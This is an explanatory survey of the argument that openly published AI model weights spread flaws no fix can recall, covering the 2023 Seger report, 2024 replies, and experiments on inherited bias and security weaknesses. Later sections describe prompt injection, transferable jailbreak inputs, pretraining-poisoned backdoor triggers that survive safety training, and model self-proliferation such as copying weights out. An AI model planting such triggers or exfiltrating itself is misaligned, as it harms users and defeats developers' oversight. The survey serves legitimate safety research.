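# The argument that open release of capable AI models spreads flaws that cannot be recalled, and the replies to it

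## The argument in the September 2023 report

Open release means publishing an AI model so that anyone can download, run and change it. Supporters value it because it spreads the benefits of AI and lets outsiders examine how models behave. One argument against it is that a flaw in a published model passes into everything people build on that model, and no later correction can reach every copy. The dispute is mostly about foundation models, which a developer trains on broad data and others adapt to many tasks. Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) introduced the term in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, choosing "foundation" because such a model is incomplete in itself and serves as a common base for other people's work.

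To release a model openly, a developer publishes its weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) estimated that the largest version of Meta's Llama 2 cost between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train. But anyone could run its weights, about 129 gigabytes of data, on hardware rented for about $4 an hour. Anyone with the weights can also fine-tune the model by training it further on new data to change or specialise its behaviour.

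A developer can instead keep the weights private and offer access through an API, which lets outside programs send requests to the model and receive its answers. The model stays on machines that the developer or a host controls, so the developer can screen requests, block a customer or replace the model with a corrected version.

Major developers disagreed about this choice in 2023. In February Meta offered its model LLaMA to approved researchers only. About a week later somebody leaked the weights on the internet forum 4chan, after which anyone could download them. Guzman (2023), in *Meta’s large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I*, described the debate that followed between researchers who wanted more outsiders to examine such systems and critics who feared that bad actors would tamper with them. In July Meta itself published the weights of Llama 2, while OpenAI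 kept GPT-4 behind an API.

### Authors and scope

Elizabeth Seger of the Centre for the Governance of AI, which researches AI policy, led the 22 people who wrote *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*. Twelve of them gave the Centre as an affiliation. The rest came from universities, think tanks and a consultancy's research institute, except for one who worked independently. They state on the first page that, because the group is so large, being an author does not mean endorsing every claim, and does not imply that the author's organisation endorses the paper. Seger and two of her co-authors, Ben Bucknall and Richard Moulange, later worked with Bengio, Clare and colleagues on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, as did Sayash Kapoor, the lead author of a 2024 reply to arguments of this kind.

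Seger and colleagues call a model "highly capable" if it performs well across a broad range of cognitive tasks, often as well as a human or better. They call it "open-source" if anyone can freely download its weights and architecture (the code that specifies the model's structure), whatever the licence. They accept that Llama 2 fails the stricter definition software developers apply, because its licence rules out some uses.

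Seger and colleagues sort the risks of open release into two classes: malicious use, which they cover in about four pages, and the spread of unresolved flaws, which they cover in little more than one. The discussion of flaws, in Section 3.2, is about people who build "downstream", that is, on a model someone else made, and who mostly mean well. Seger and colleagues expect well-intentioned commercial, scientific and personal projects to be more common than malicious ones.

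### The six steps

Seger and colleagues do not number their steps. Laid out in order, the argument runs as follows.

1. Other people reuse the model. Some apply it to tasks that no risk assessment covered, some fine-tune or otherwise alter it, and some combine it with other models, tools and services. As examples of combination the paper offers AutoGPT, a program that lets GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 pursue a goal over many turns by generating its own follow-up prompts, and ChemCrow, which connects a language model to 17 chemistry tools.

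2. The model's flaws travel with it. One example is biased and discriminatory behaviour. Another is vulnerability to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads and the model obeys them. A third is vulnerability to adversarial attacks, in which someone crafts an input, sometimes a meaningless-looking string of characters, that makes the model misbehave. The list also includes "autonomous self-proliferation abilities", such as copying its own weights out of the developer's systems or acquiring money and computing power without permission. Bommasani and colleagues had made the general point two years earlier, writing that "any flaws in the model are blindly inherited by all adapted models". Seger and colleagues cite research that documents the flaws themselves, but none that measures how much of a flaw survives when somebody adapts the model.

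3. Adaptation can undo old fixes and create new flaws. A developer tests the model it is about to publish. It cannot test the versions that others will make from it, and safeguards that held in the original may fail after fine-tuning. Some safeguards never enter the weights at all. The safety filter of the image generator Stable Diffusion sat in the program that ran the model, so a developer who wrote a new program for the same weights could leave the filter behind without meaning any harm.

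4. The developer loses the means to intervene. A company that offers a model through an API can monitor what customers do with it, including the data they use for fine-tuning, and Seger and colleagues think this "may go some way towards mitigating" the harm. Once the weights are public there is no such recourse, because the developer cannot delete the copies on other people's machines.

5. A fix, if one exists, may never reach the copies in use. The evidence here comes from open-source software, where downstream developers and users skip patches more often than not, even when the licence obliges them to install them. Many do not know that their version is out of date. Others find that the new version does not work with the rest of their software. Seger and colleagues expect the same of foundation models, with the added difficulty that people will put a given model to far more uses than a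 given piece of software.

6. Some users have reason to refuse the fix. A software patch usually benefits the person who installs it, because the program runs better and is harder to attack. A safety fix to a highly capable model often removes something the model could do before. The paper's example is an image generator that can produce nude art. Someone who wants to go on producing it has a reason to stay on the old version, and in some cases a reason to keep quiet about the risks and weaknesses they know of.

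Reuse, inheritance and the undoing of fixes also occur with closed models. AutoGPT ran on two of them, and OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 through its API. The case against publishing weights rests on what can happen after someone discovers a flaw. Bommasani and colleagues had pointed out that every system built on a shared foundation model may inherit its biases, but may also gain at once when that model improves. Both are roughly true behind an API, since a developer who corrects the model and retires the old version changes every product that calls it. When the weights are published, anyone who has downloaded them keeps the flawed version until they obtain the corrected one.

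But an API gives the developer control only as long as the weights stay private, as the LLaMA leak had already shown. Seger and colleagues expect leaks to be frequent, since the files are small enough to share easily and without trace. After a leak, the developer of a closed model is in much the same position as one who published the weights on purpose.

Later documents treat it as settled that released models cannot be recalled. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), nobody can roll back all existing copies of a published model or ensure that all of them receive safety updates. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (August 2026) described the risks as spreading "internationally and irreversibly once weights are released". That passage is about misuse, but the reasoning applies whether or not anyone intends harm. The document's research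 priorities include tools for tracing harmful models in circulation, which suggests that developers can know little today about where their weights have gone.

The claim that users will resist safety fixes, by contrast, is about behaviour, and Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, had already met some resistance in November 2022. Version 2.0 of its image generator produced better and larger pictures. Meyer (2022) reported in *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint* that it also made sexual content and pictures of celebrities harder to generate. It no longer imitated named artists on request. The company had removed sexual images from the training data because, its founder Emad Mostaque told users, a model able to draw both children and pornography was a recipe for disaster. Some users called this censorship, and The Decoder, a technology news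 site, reported protests. These complaints are weaker evidence for the argument than refusals to update would be, because the argument depends on people staying with the old version. The better pictures also gave users a reason to switch, despite the lost functions.

The incentive to fix a flaw also depends on who the flaw harms. A company whose customer-service bot obeys instructions hidden in an email is itself harmed, so it has a strong reason to want a fix. If a model is biased against job applicants, it mainly harms them, and the employer who runs it may not notice. The image generator is the hardest case because the user wants the function that the fix would remove.

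### Why model flaws are harder to fix than software bugs

All this would matter less if model flaws were easy to repair. In Section 3.1.3 Seger and colleagues argue that they are not. They take their framework from Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, who asked when publishing a piece of research gives more help to people who would misuse it and when it gives more to people who would guard against misuse. The answer depends on five factors:

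- Counterfactual possession: would attackers or defenders get the knowledge anyway? If so, publication changes little.
- Absorption and application capacity: can they understand what they read and put it to use?
- Resources for finding solutions: how many more people will work on defences once the knowledge is public?
- Availability of effective solutions: does a good defence exist, and can a superficial change remove the weakness, or does it lie in the fundamentals of the system?
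- Difficulty and cost of propagating solutions: can one party impose the solution centrally, as when a company changes the code of its website, or must a large population act?

Ordinary software does well on this test. Attackers can often find a bug for themselves, so they learn little from disclosure. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch usually removes the problem entirely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with building locks. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was for owners to replace the whole system by hand, building by building, all over the world. Published weights resemble the locks in this respect, since each holder has to act separately.

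Seger and colleagues give several reasons why a good fix for a flaw in a foundation model may not exist. Researchers don't understand the inner workings of advanced models well enough to reliably locate the source of a failure. Models learn some flaws, especially bias, from their training data, and it may be impossible to remove all bias from that data. Outputs also vary by chance, so a developer may reduce bad answers without eliminating them. Models cannot reliably distinguish injected instructions from normal input. Some kinds of misuse also call for changes in society as well as in the technology.

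Only the last of these reasons comes from Shevlane and Dafoe. They thought AI misuse was hard to defend against because it exploits social habits. Their example is a fraud in which criminals imitated a chief executive's voice by telephone. People recognise each other by voice, and no one can patch that habit. They wrote that digital systems are generally the easiest to patch at scale. Seger and colleagues added the claim that a model itself is hard to repair, so that claim depends on the technical reasons they give for it.

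Shevlane and Dafoe's 2020 framework also largely sets aside accidental harm. They exclude technology with an "unsafe defect" from their main analysis and return to it only in an appendix, where they suggest that careless users could take the place of attackers. They say a key solution in such cases is to fix the technology itself. Researchers might do this before publication, for instance by withholding a text generator until it no longer produces offensive language, or other researchers might do it afterwards. The appendix therefore gives some support to both sides, since publication may bring in the people who repair the flaw, but their repair then has to reach everyone who already has a copy.

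Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publication in AI would do more harm than good to security "in a significant fraction of cases", and more often than in computer security. Seger and colleagues restate this more broadly, saying that the balance will probably tip towards attackers as models become more capable and complex. They too call the conclusion tentative, since the balance will differ with the model, its uses and the components that a developer releases, and better defences may appear. They still maintain that open release of AI favours attackers more than open release of software does.

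### Misaligned goals

Section 3.2 does not use the word "misalignment", which usually refers to a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend. The nearest item on the list of flaws is self-proliferation, which the paper elsewhere calls "more speculative" than the other dangers it describes. Self-proliferation is an ability rather than an aim, since a model might be able to copy itself but have no tendency to do so.

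Applying the argument to misaligned goals is therefore an inference, though the wording allows it. Seger and colleagues write of "unresolved safety issues" in general, and a hidden tendency to act against users' wishes would be one. If training had fixed such a tendency in the weights, every copy would contain it, and models derived from those copies might keep it. The inference also assumes that fine-tuning leaves goals largely intact and that developers could miss the problem before release, and the paper makes neither claim. It is also not obvious that users would refuse the fix in this case, since few people want a model that works against them.

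### What the paper recommends

Seger and colleagues argue that openly releasing certain highly capable models "likely to be developed in the near future" may carry risks extreme enough to outweigh the benefits. They recommend that developers not release those models openly, "at least not initially", but say developers might do so later, once society is more resilient and safety methods have improved. In a footnote, they say they are not claiming "that existing models are already too risky" and make no prediction about the next generation. Elsewhere, they call it prudent to assume that the next generation could be capable enough to pose extreme risks. This is much more urgent in tone than the footnote but compatible with it, since one can prepare for a danger without predicting it.

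This recommendation rests on the risk of misuse as well as the spread of flaws. Seger and colleagues' examples of models they would hold back all concern misuse: help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and highly effective manipulation. They draw a milder conclusion from Section 3.2. Developers should weigh the downstream harm before they publish and consider less risky ways to obtain the benefits of openness, such as outside scrutiny. Legislators should make developers and others who control AI systems liable for the effects.

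The executive summary connects the two lines of argument. It gives the difficulty of getting improvements adopted downstream as one reason to think that open release will favour attackers, because attackers can keep exploiting a weakness that well-meaning users leave unrepaired.

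## The 2024 replies from Meta and from Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues

Seger and colleagues were mainly concerned with what happens after someone discovers a flaw, while the replies that followed in 2024 focused more on how flaws are discovered. The reasoning was that if anyone can examine a model, people will find its flaws sooner and more people will be able to help fix them.

### Meta's letter

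Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, put this case most directly in *Open Source AI is the Path Forward*, a letter he published in July 2024 along with the weights of Llama 3.1. He divided the harms of AI into intentional harm, which a bad actor sets out to cause with a model, and unintentional harm, which happens even though the people running the system did not want it. His examples of unintentional harm were a model that gives bad health advice and, in "more futuristic scenarios", models that replicate themselves or pursue some goal to the detriment of humanity. He thought most of the concerns people have about AI were about unintentional harm.

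Seger and colleagues had made much the same distinction between misuse and unresolved flaws, and self-replication appears on both lists. But Zuckerberg reached the opposite conclusion, arguing that open models should be "significantly safer" against unintentional harm because they are more transparent and "can be widely scrutinized". He added that open-source software has historically been more secure for the same reason.

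His only evidence for this claim was the history of software. He also did not discuss what happens to the copies already in use when someone finds a flaw. Elsewhere in the letter, he reported that many organisations do not want a closed provider to be able to change their model, alter the terms of use or stop serving them. Open weights offer a real advantage here to a business that needs its product to behave consistently. But a provider's power to change a model without asking its customers also lets it correct a flaw for all of them at once. An organisation that chooses open weights to avoid unwanted changes must also decide for itself whether to apply each safety fix.

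Zuckerberg went further and said that Llama would probably be safer than closed models, but he meant Llama used with safety systems such as Llama Guard, which Meta supplies to screen the model's inputs and outputs. These systems are separate from the model's weights, as Stable Diffusion's filter was, so they protect users only if the product's developer includes them.

### How far the comparison with software goes

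In 2024, staff of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) drew the same comparison in *With Open Source Artificial Intelligence, Don't Forget the Lessons of Open Source*, writing that public study can help secure open models much as it strengthens open-source software. They too divided harms by whether the organisation running the model wants them to occur. They observed that most of the debate had been about malicious users, and wrote that unwanted harms were "equally deserving of attention". They also thought unwanted harms were easier to prevent, because the organisation running the model wants to prevent them too.

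That addresses part of the worry that users will refuse safety fixes, but less of it when the harm falls on someone else, as with a biased hiring tool.

CISA added, however, that when a developer publishes weights and training code but not the training data, users have only a limited ability to "understand, verify, or mitigate any vulnerabilities". A reviewer who reads a program's source code can often point to the faulty line and propose a replacement for others to check, but nobody can find a model's mistake by reading through the billions of numbers that make up its weights. Bateman, Baer and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Open vs. Closed*, agreed that people cannot yet analyse models as fully as ordinary code, even when the developer releases the weights and documents them extensively. Seger was one of the 18 signatories, whom the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace had brought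 together from AI companies, universities and civil society.

Outsiders can still learn a lot from weights by running the model under many conditions, altering it and watching what changes. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the part of the US Commerce Department that studied open weights for the President, took this view in the *Public Safety* chapter of its 2024 report. It judged that most useful testing requires access to the weights, though the most exhaustive testing requires more than that. It also expected outsiders to fix problems. For instance, a company that turns a general model into a therapy chatbot can add filters for harmful mental-health content that the original developer might never have thought of.

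A local repair of this kind needs no central distribution, so it partly answers the flaw argument. However, it protects only the product whose builder made it. NTIA accepted that nobody can feasibly reverse the release of weights, but it did not ask how a patch made in one place would reach the other copies in use. The record of open-source software is not reassuring on this point. Zuckerberg praised the scrutiny it receives, but its users skip patches more often than not.

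### Kapoor and colleagues on marginal risk

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024), the most detailed academic reply, appeared five months before Meta's letter. It set out the benefits and risks of publishing weights. Its 25 authors included Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, Joelle Pineau of Meta, and Rishi Bommasani, who had also led the 2021 paper that warned of inherited flaws.

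Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues conceded two important steps of the argument: the developer cannot revoke existing copies, and it does not normally see how people use the model. They noted a partial exception to the second step, because some people run open models on commercial hosting platforms. The companies that run these platforms know which models their customers use, and a developer may be able to arrange monitoring with them.

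Their main contribution was a framework for assessing marginal risk, the risk that open models add to what closed models and existing technology already pose. An open language model that can recite facts about dangerous pathogens, for example, adds little if the same facts are a web search away. The framework has six steps:

1. Name the threat and the people likely to carry it out.
2. Establish how much of that risk exists without open models.
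3. Establish what defences exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the addition.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues judged seven earlier studies by these steps and found six of them incomplete. They also applied the framework to two kinds of misuse, and found that the marginal risk was low for software that automatically finds security holes and considerable for sexual images faked without the subject's consent.

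All of this concerns intentional misuse. In a footnote, Kapoor and colleagues set aside "speculative AI takeover scenarios", and they acknowledged that the framework cannot account for "unknown unknowns", meaning risks that nobody has any prior understanding of. Some undiscovered flaws would be among these.

The September 2023 paper was one of the seven studies, but Kapoor and colleagues assessed only its discussion of cyberattacks. In their appendix, they found that it described the threat (AI-written malware) in very broad terms, identified no clear attackers, and gave no evidence that open models had contributed to any incident. They cited Section 3.2, which contains the flaw argument, only as one of the places where such evidence was missing. They also cautioned that an incomplete assessment is not necessarily wrong. The paper's low marks are therefore not a judgment of its claim that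 flaws spread but fixes do not.

The idea of marginal risk can still make that claim more precise. A flaw in a closed model also reaches every product built on it, so open release adds only the harm done by copies that stay unrepaired, minus the harm that earlier discovery prevents. Kapoor and colleagues warned against assuming that closed release is intrinsically safer and urged people to examine how well its safeguards work in practice. The *International AI Safety Report* warned of an opposite danger, which it compared to boiling a frog. If people measure each new model only against the last, many small additions could add up to a risk they would never have accepted at the start. It proposed fixing a tolerable level of risk first.

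### What openness does for finding and containing flaws

Two of the benefits that Kapoor and colleagues described bear directly on flaws, and one of them is scrutiny. The groups that digital products harm are often underrepresented among developers, and wider scrutiny, including by members of those groups, has exposed problems that developers missed. This is a good argument for outside scrutiny but a weaker one for publishing weights. The examples they cited include Sweeney's 2013 study of discrimination in online advertising and Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 study of commercial software that classifies faces by gender. In both cases, researchers found the problem by testing a commercial product from the outside.

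The other benefit concerns what they called monoculture. When many applications depend on one model, they may all fail in the same way, as the Meltdown and Spectre weaknesses of 2018 exposed computers everywhere because so many used similar processors. People can customise open models more freely, so the products built on them may differ more in behaviour, and a single failure may do less damage. This is plausible, but it depends on customisation removing or weakening the flaw. And the more the copies differ, the less likely one correction is to suit them all.

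Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged some limits of openness. With only the weights, researchers cannot trace how a bias arose, because that requires comparing the model with its training data, which most developers of open models do not release. Developers of open models also tend to lack the user feedback and usage logs that closed developers learn from, so a closed developer may notice some flaws first. The paper does not measure how quickly anyone finds or repairs flaws in either kind of model.

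The two groups disagreed more sharply over the liability laws that Seger and colleagues wanted. Seger and colleagues argued that developers should think harder before releasing a model because they lose control of it afterwards. Kapoor and colleagues saw the same loss of control as a reason not to hold developers responsible for downstream use. They replied to proposals of this type that open developers can barely monitor or restrict what others do, so such a responsibility would be hard, perhaps impossible, to meet.

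### Scrutiny without published weights

Seger and colleagues had anticipated the case for scrutiny. In Section 4.1 of their paper, they accepted that openness brings in more testers, with more varied expertise, than any company could employ. They then distinguished discrete bugs from complex safety problems. Discrete bugs are self-contained faults, such as a glitch in the interface or a failure in the login system. Extra testers help to find them, but the developer can usually fix them cheaply in-house. Complex safety problems include unplanned abilities that may come to light months after release. They thought a large pool of outsiders would be "instrumental" for these problems. Some testers would also need to fine-tune the model, because certain behaviours appear only after the weights change.

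So outside testers are most useful for the problems that Section 3.1.3 of the same paper describes as hardest to fix. Finding these problems early may warn users without giving them a fix, although the developer of a closed model can still withdraw it or go back to an earlier version.

Seger and colleagues proposed several ways to get much of the scrutiny without publishing the weights, and acknowledged weaknesses in each. In a staged release, the developer offers progressively larger versions through an API and studies how people use each one before offering the next. This delays the benefits, and the developer may lose customers to competitors that release sooner. Developers can also let outside auditors test a model before release, as OpenAI did when the Alignment Research Center tested GPT-4 for dangerous capabilities. Auditors who need deeper access could download the weights under restrictions,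 which risks a leak, or use a "research API" that gives them more freedom to fine-tune than ordinary customers have. But auditing was a young field, it was difficult to judge an auditor's skill, and a company that chose its own auditor could pick a friendly one. Seger and colleagues suggested that governments consider making audits mandatory for large and potentially dangerous models.

A bounty programme, which pays members of the public to report problems, reaches more people. OpenAI ran an early trial for ChatGPT that drew over 1,500 submissions for $20,000 worth of API credit, but noted that these seemed to reveal little its own testers had not already found. This may be because those testers had been thorough, or because people who can only type prompts are unlikely to find what remains. Seger and colleagues said it was unclear how much working through an API limits testers, and conceded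 that it is difficult to reproduce every advantage of openness.

Research has since given some support to the other side of this exchange. In 2023 Seger and colleagues doubted that releasing the largest models would do much yet for interpretability, the study of how models work internally, because its methods could not handle models of that size. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026), which Seger co-wrote, credits the open release of DeepSeek R1, a Chinese model, with enabling independent safety research on a system close to the most advanced.

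### Common ground after 2024

Seger and her co-authors do not appear to have published a point-by-point answer to Zuckerberg or to Kapoor and colleagues, but the two sides wrote several documents together. Peter Henderson and Aviya Skowron, who had worked on Kapoor and colleagues' reply, signed the Carnegie paper by Bateman and colleagues alongside Seger. Bateman and colleagues accepted that published weights can help independent researchers "identify and help fix design flaws", and also that harm from open models can be irrevocable. They knew of no compelling evidence that any major company had released an open model it clearly should have kept back, though they called this judgement tentative. They were no more confident about closed models, because companies' monitoring practices were so immature and opaque that it was hard to tell how often the theoretical safety advantage of closed release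 existed in practice. *Open horizons*, a 2024 report from Seger's new employer, the think tank Demos, likewise "does not pit risks against benefits" and concentrates on the evidence people need before releasing a model.

The *International AI Safety Report*, to which Seger, Kapoor and Bommasani all contributed, comes closest to weighing the two arguments against each other. It notes that downstream developers are not guaranteed to adopt an update, but also that many more people can test an open model, which helps to correct more flaws "in future releases". Such testing may well improve the next model, but it does not help people who keep using the current one.

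Casper and colleagues give an example of a developer fixing a flaw for all users at once. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model. Outside evaluators found, without needing access to the weights, that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to an earlier version. OpenAI could not have replaced every downloaded copy of gpt-oss-120b, an open model with more than 3 million downloads a month.

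### A worked example

Whether earlier discovery makes up for incomplete adoption depends on how much earlier the flaw is found and how many products adopt the fix. As an example with invented figures, suppose that 1,000 products run on the same flawed model for 365 days. Each day that one product runs with the flaw counts as one product-day of exposure. Suppose also that a complete fix is ready as soon as someone finds the flaw, and that whoever adopts it does so at once.

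If the model is closed and its developer finds the flaw on day 60, the developer fixes all 1,000 products at once, so exposure is 60 × 1,000, or 60,000 product-days. If the model is open, outsiders find the flaw on day 10, but only 30% of the products receive the fix. All 1,000 are exposed for 10 days, which makes 10,000 product-days, and 700 remain exposed for the remaining 355 days of the year, which adds 248,500.

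| Model | Day of discovery | Share of products that take the fix | Product-days of exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 60 | 100% | 60,000 |
| Open | 10 | 30% | 258,500 |
| Open | 10 | 86% | 59,700 |
| Closed | Never | None | 365,000 |

Open release does as well as the closed model when about 86% of products adopt the fix. At 30% adoption, open release still does better if the closed developer never finds the flaw or finds it after day 258. Zuckerberg's argument is therefore strongest for flaws that a company would overlook for most of a year or would not much want to look for.

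By the same arithmetic, scrutiny prevents less exposure when adoption is low. Each day sooner that outsiders find the flaw prevents 1,000 product-days of exposure if everyone takes the fix, but only 300 if 30% do. At 30% adoption, exposure would still have been 255,800 product-days if they had found the flaw on day 1.

Several of the assumptions could be wrong in either direction. A 50-day advantage for outsiders may be too generous, because closed developers can study their usage logs. But old products are retired and new ones will probably start from the corrected version, so the share of flawed products would fall even if nobody updated an old one. Discoveries made on open models can also apply to closed ones. Seger and colleagues described an attack that researchers developed on two open models, Llama 2 and Vicuna, and that also worked against GPT-4, Bard and Claude. Publishing such a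 finding warns the developers of closed models but also informs attackers. The example also starts with the flaw in all 1,000 products. Many builders of open-model products will have fine-tuned their copies, and if that removes the flaw from some of them, exposure under open release is lower than the table suggests.

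## Experiments on whether flaws pass to derived models, 2022 to 2026

Researchers have tested how much of a flaw survives when somebody adapts a model. Most of their experiments follow the stages of building a language model. In pretraining, the developer produces a base model by training it to predict text from a very large collection. In post-training, the developer fine-tunes the base model on a smaller set of examples so that it follows instructions and refuses harmful requests. People who download the weights may then fine-tune the model again for their own purposes.

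### Bias

An early direct test, published in May 2022, partly contradicts Seger and colleagues' paper, which appeared sixteen months later. In *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022) altered the bias of RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, fine-tuned each altered version on the same data, and checked whether the bias of the fine-tuned model changed too. They did this for two tasks, guessing people's occupations from online biographies and flagging toxic comments. In some runs they altered the base model with a debiasing algorithm, and in others they added random noise to its weights or skipped pretraining altogether.

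Debiasing the base model hardly changed the bias of the finished models. However much debiasing the researchers applied, the occupation classifier was still 1.3 times as likely to identify a male surgeon correctly as a female one. The fine-tuning data explained far more of the difference between occupations than the base model did. But pretraining did have some effect. When the researchers deleted every mention of words such as "gay" from the fine-tuning data, a model without pretraining lost its bias against comments containing those words, while the pretrained model kept it. Steed and colleagues warned that their results might not hold for other tasks. RoBERTa is also far smaller than the models that Seger and colleagues had in mind.

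Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, ran a similar test on newer models and found more inheritance. They first trained versions of Llama 3.1, Phi-3 and Gemma 2, with 2 to 8 billion weights, to give "women" and "men" nearly equal probability as answers to questions such as who often has difficulty repaying a loan. Then they fine-tuned the models to make predictions about people's income, employment or credit. In 23 of 27 comparisons, the corrected models treated men and women more equally than models that had skipped the first step.

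But the improvements were often slight. In Llama, the correction cut the gap between the two answers from 0.56 to 0.06. After fine-tuning, the rates at which the model predicted a high income for men and for women still differed by 30.3 percentage points, compared with 30.8 without the correction. On the credit data, the corresponding gap rose from 5.0 to 11.8 points with the correction. Some bias evidently passes from the base model to the product, but much less than "blindly inherited" suggests.

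In *Bias after Prompting* (2025), Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues at Apple compared base models with the instruction-following versions made from them, measuring how strongly each model associated 40 occupations with men or women. The patterns in the two versions were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.99 for Mistral 7B and 0.98 for Falcon 40B. Average bias fell from 41% to 34% in Mistral and from 31% to 29% in Falcon. These correlations do not show that the base model caused the later bias, and the researchers do not claim that they do. Steed and colleagues had also found a correlation, though weaker, and traced most of it to stereotypes in both the pretraining and the fine-tuning data.

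Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, tested whether models' cognitive biases come from pretraining or from instruction data. They fine-tuned two base models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each other's instruction data as well as on their own. They repeated each run three times with different random settings and scored every resulting model on 32 biases, such as judging a treatment differently when it is described in terms of survival rather than death. They then compared the models to see whether biases were more alike among those that shared a base, which would point to pretraining, or among those that shared instruction data.

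The models grouped mainly by base model. On a scale where 1 means perfectly separate groups, grouping by base model scored 0.104, by instruction data 0.028 and at random 0.014. These scores are all low, so the groups overlapped a great deal, but the researchers found the same pattern in versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other people had fine-tuned.

Both base models scored close to zero on one of the 32 biases, the tendency to accept a valid argument more readily when its conclusion is believable. After instruction tuning, OLMo scored −0.32 and T5 scored 0.50. Most versions had scores with the same sign as others built on the same base model, even when tuned on the other model's data. A developer who tested only the base model would therefore have learned little about how its descendants would behave, and might have missed an inherited flaw.

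Post-training also adds biases. In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) tested Olmo-3-7B at every stage of its training by asking for thousands of arbitrary choices, such as a random butterfly. They measured how often it repeated an answer and whether the answer changed when they reworded the question. Preferences that persisted after rewording were mostly present after pretraining and barely grew, from 9.8% of questions to 12.6%. Preferences that depended on the wording rose from 8.0% to 38.9%.

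The researchers also tried to remove these preferences, and concluded that the stable ones are harder to shift. Further fine-tuning reduced them by 4.5 percentage points, compared with 10.3 for the wording-dependent ones. But the stable preferences were rarer to begin with, so both kinds fell by about two-fifths. Instructing the model without changing its weights removed 15% of the stable preferences and 23% of the others. A preference for monarch butterflies is harmless, and Vo and colleagues did not test whether social bias behaves the same way.

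The effect of post-training on social bias varies. *Bias Similarity Measurement* (2024) reports that instruction tuning usually reduced stereotyping but increased it in two small models, LLaMA 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) cites hiring research by Wang and colleagues in which instruction-tuned models favoured female and Black applicants and disadvantaged applicants with disabilities, while the base models showed much weaker effects.

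Bias can also pass between models that share no weights, because developers often train one model on text generated by another. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) found that bias in such text can pass to the new model and grow over repeated rounds of training. Closed models can spread bias this way too, because developers need only collect their outputs.

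### Security weaknesses and hidden triggers

Fine-tuned models also inherit some of their base model's security weaknesses. In *One Leak Away*, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) collected inputs that made a base model break its safety rules and tried them on five fine-tuned versions of that model. These inputs worked better than ones the researchers had developed on unrelated models. A company that keeps its fine-tuned version private is therefore still exposed if the base model is public.

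Some flaws are hidden triggers, which are planted deliberately. Someone tampers with the training data so that the model behaves normally until a particular kind of text appears in its input, and then does something harmful. People who later build on the model may not know the trigger exists. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) planted four kinds of harmful behaviour in models of up to 7 billion weights by altering 0.1% of the pretraining data. Three of the four were still measurable after ordinary post-training.

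In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), Hu, Hu and colleagues did the same with models that act as agents and run commands on a user's computer. They trained models of three sizes from scratch, then put each through three stages of clean post-training. They counted a test case as a success for the attacker if the model misbehaved at least once in 32 attempts. By this measure, one type of trigger still worked in 92.7% of cases in the largest model, which had 4 billion weights, and another type worked in 10.5%. The first type worked in only 13.1% of cases in the smallest model, so larger models may be more vulnerable, although even the largest model tested was small by current standards.

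Ordinary testing would not have found the problem, because the models almost never misbehaved without the trigger, and they did as well as clean models on tests of ability. However, Hu and colleagues tested a developer's own training process and did not fine-tune the finished models as outsiders would.

Later training sometimes disables a trigger. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers planted one during fine-tuning, and it worked more than 90% of the time. Further clean training on preferred and rejected answers then disabled it in a Qwen model with 1.7 billion weights. The same kind of training made almost no difference in Hu and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because they had planted their triggers earlier, during pretraining, though the two studies also differ in other ways. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*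 (2025) also suggests that continued clean training may eventually remove triggers in some settings, but it does not establish how well they survive realistic safety training.

People often quantise a model, storing its weights with less precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) describes hidden behaviour that appears only after this step. Tests of the original weights would miss it, so a published model that passes them can still have flawed quantised copies.

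These are laboratory results, and evidence from models in circulation is more limited. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) examined models flagged as vulnerable on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Of the 3,765 that named a parent model, 57 had a parent that was also flagged. The paper presents this as a sign that vulnerabilities can be inherited. But those 57 are only 1.5% of the models that named a parent, so in nearly all cases the problem either arose after the parent or had gone unnoticed in it.

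### Accidental loss of safety training

Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but someone who fine-tunes a model for an innocent purpose can weaken that training without noticing. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (October 2023) showed that this happens with harmless, commonly used datasets, although harmful data does more damage. The paper appeared the month after Seger and colleagues' report and supports their claim that safeguards may fail when other people adapt a model. It adds that even "impeccable" safety training may not last through fine-tuning.

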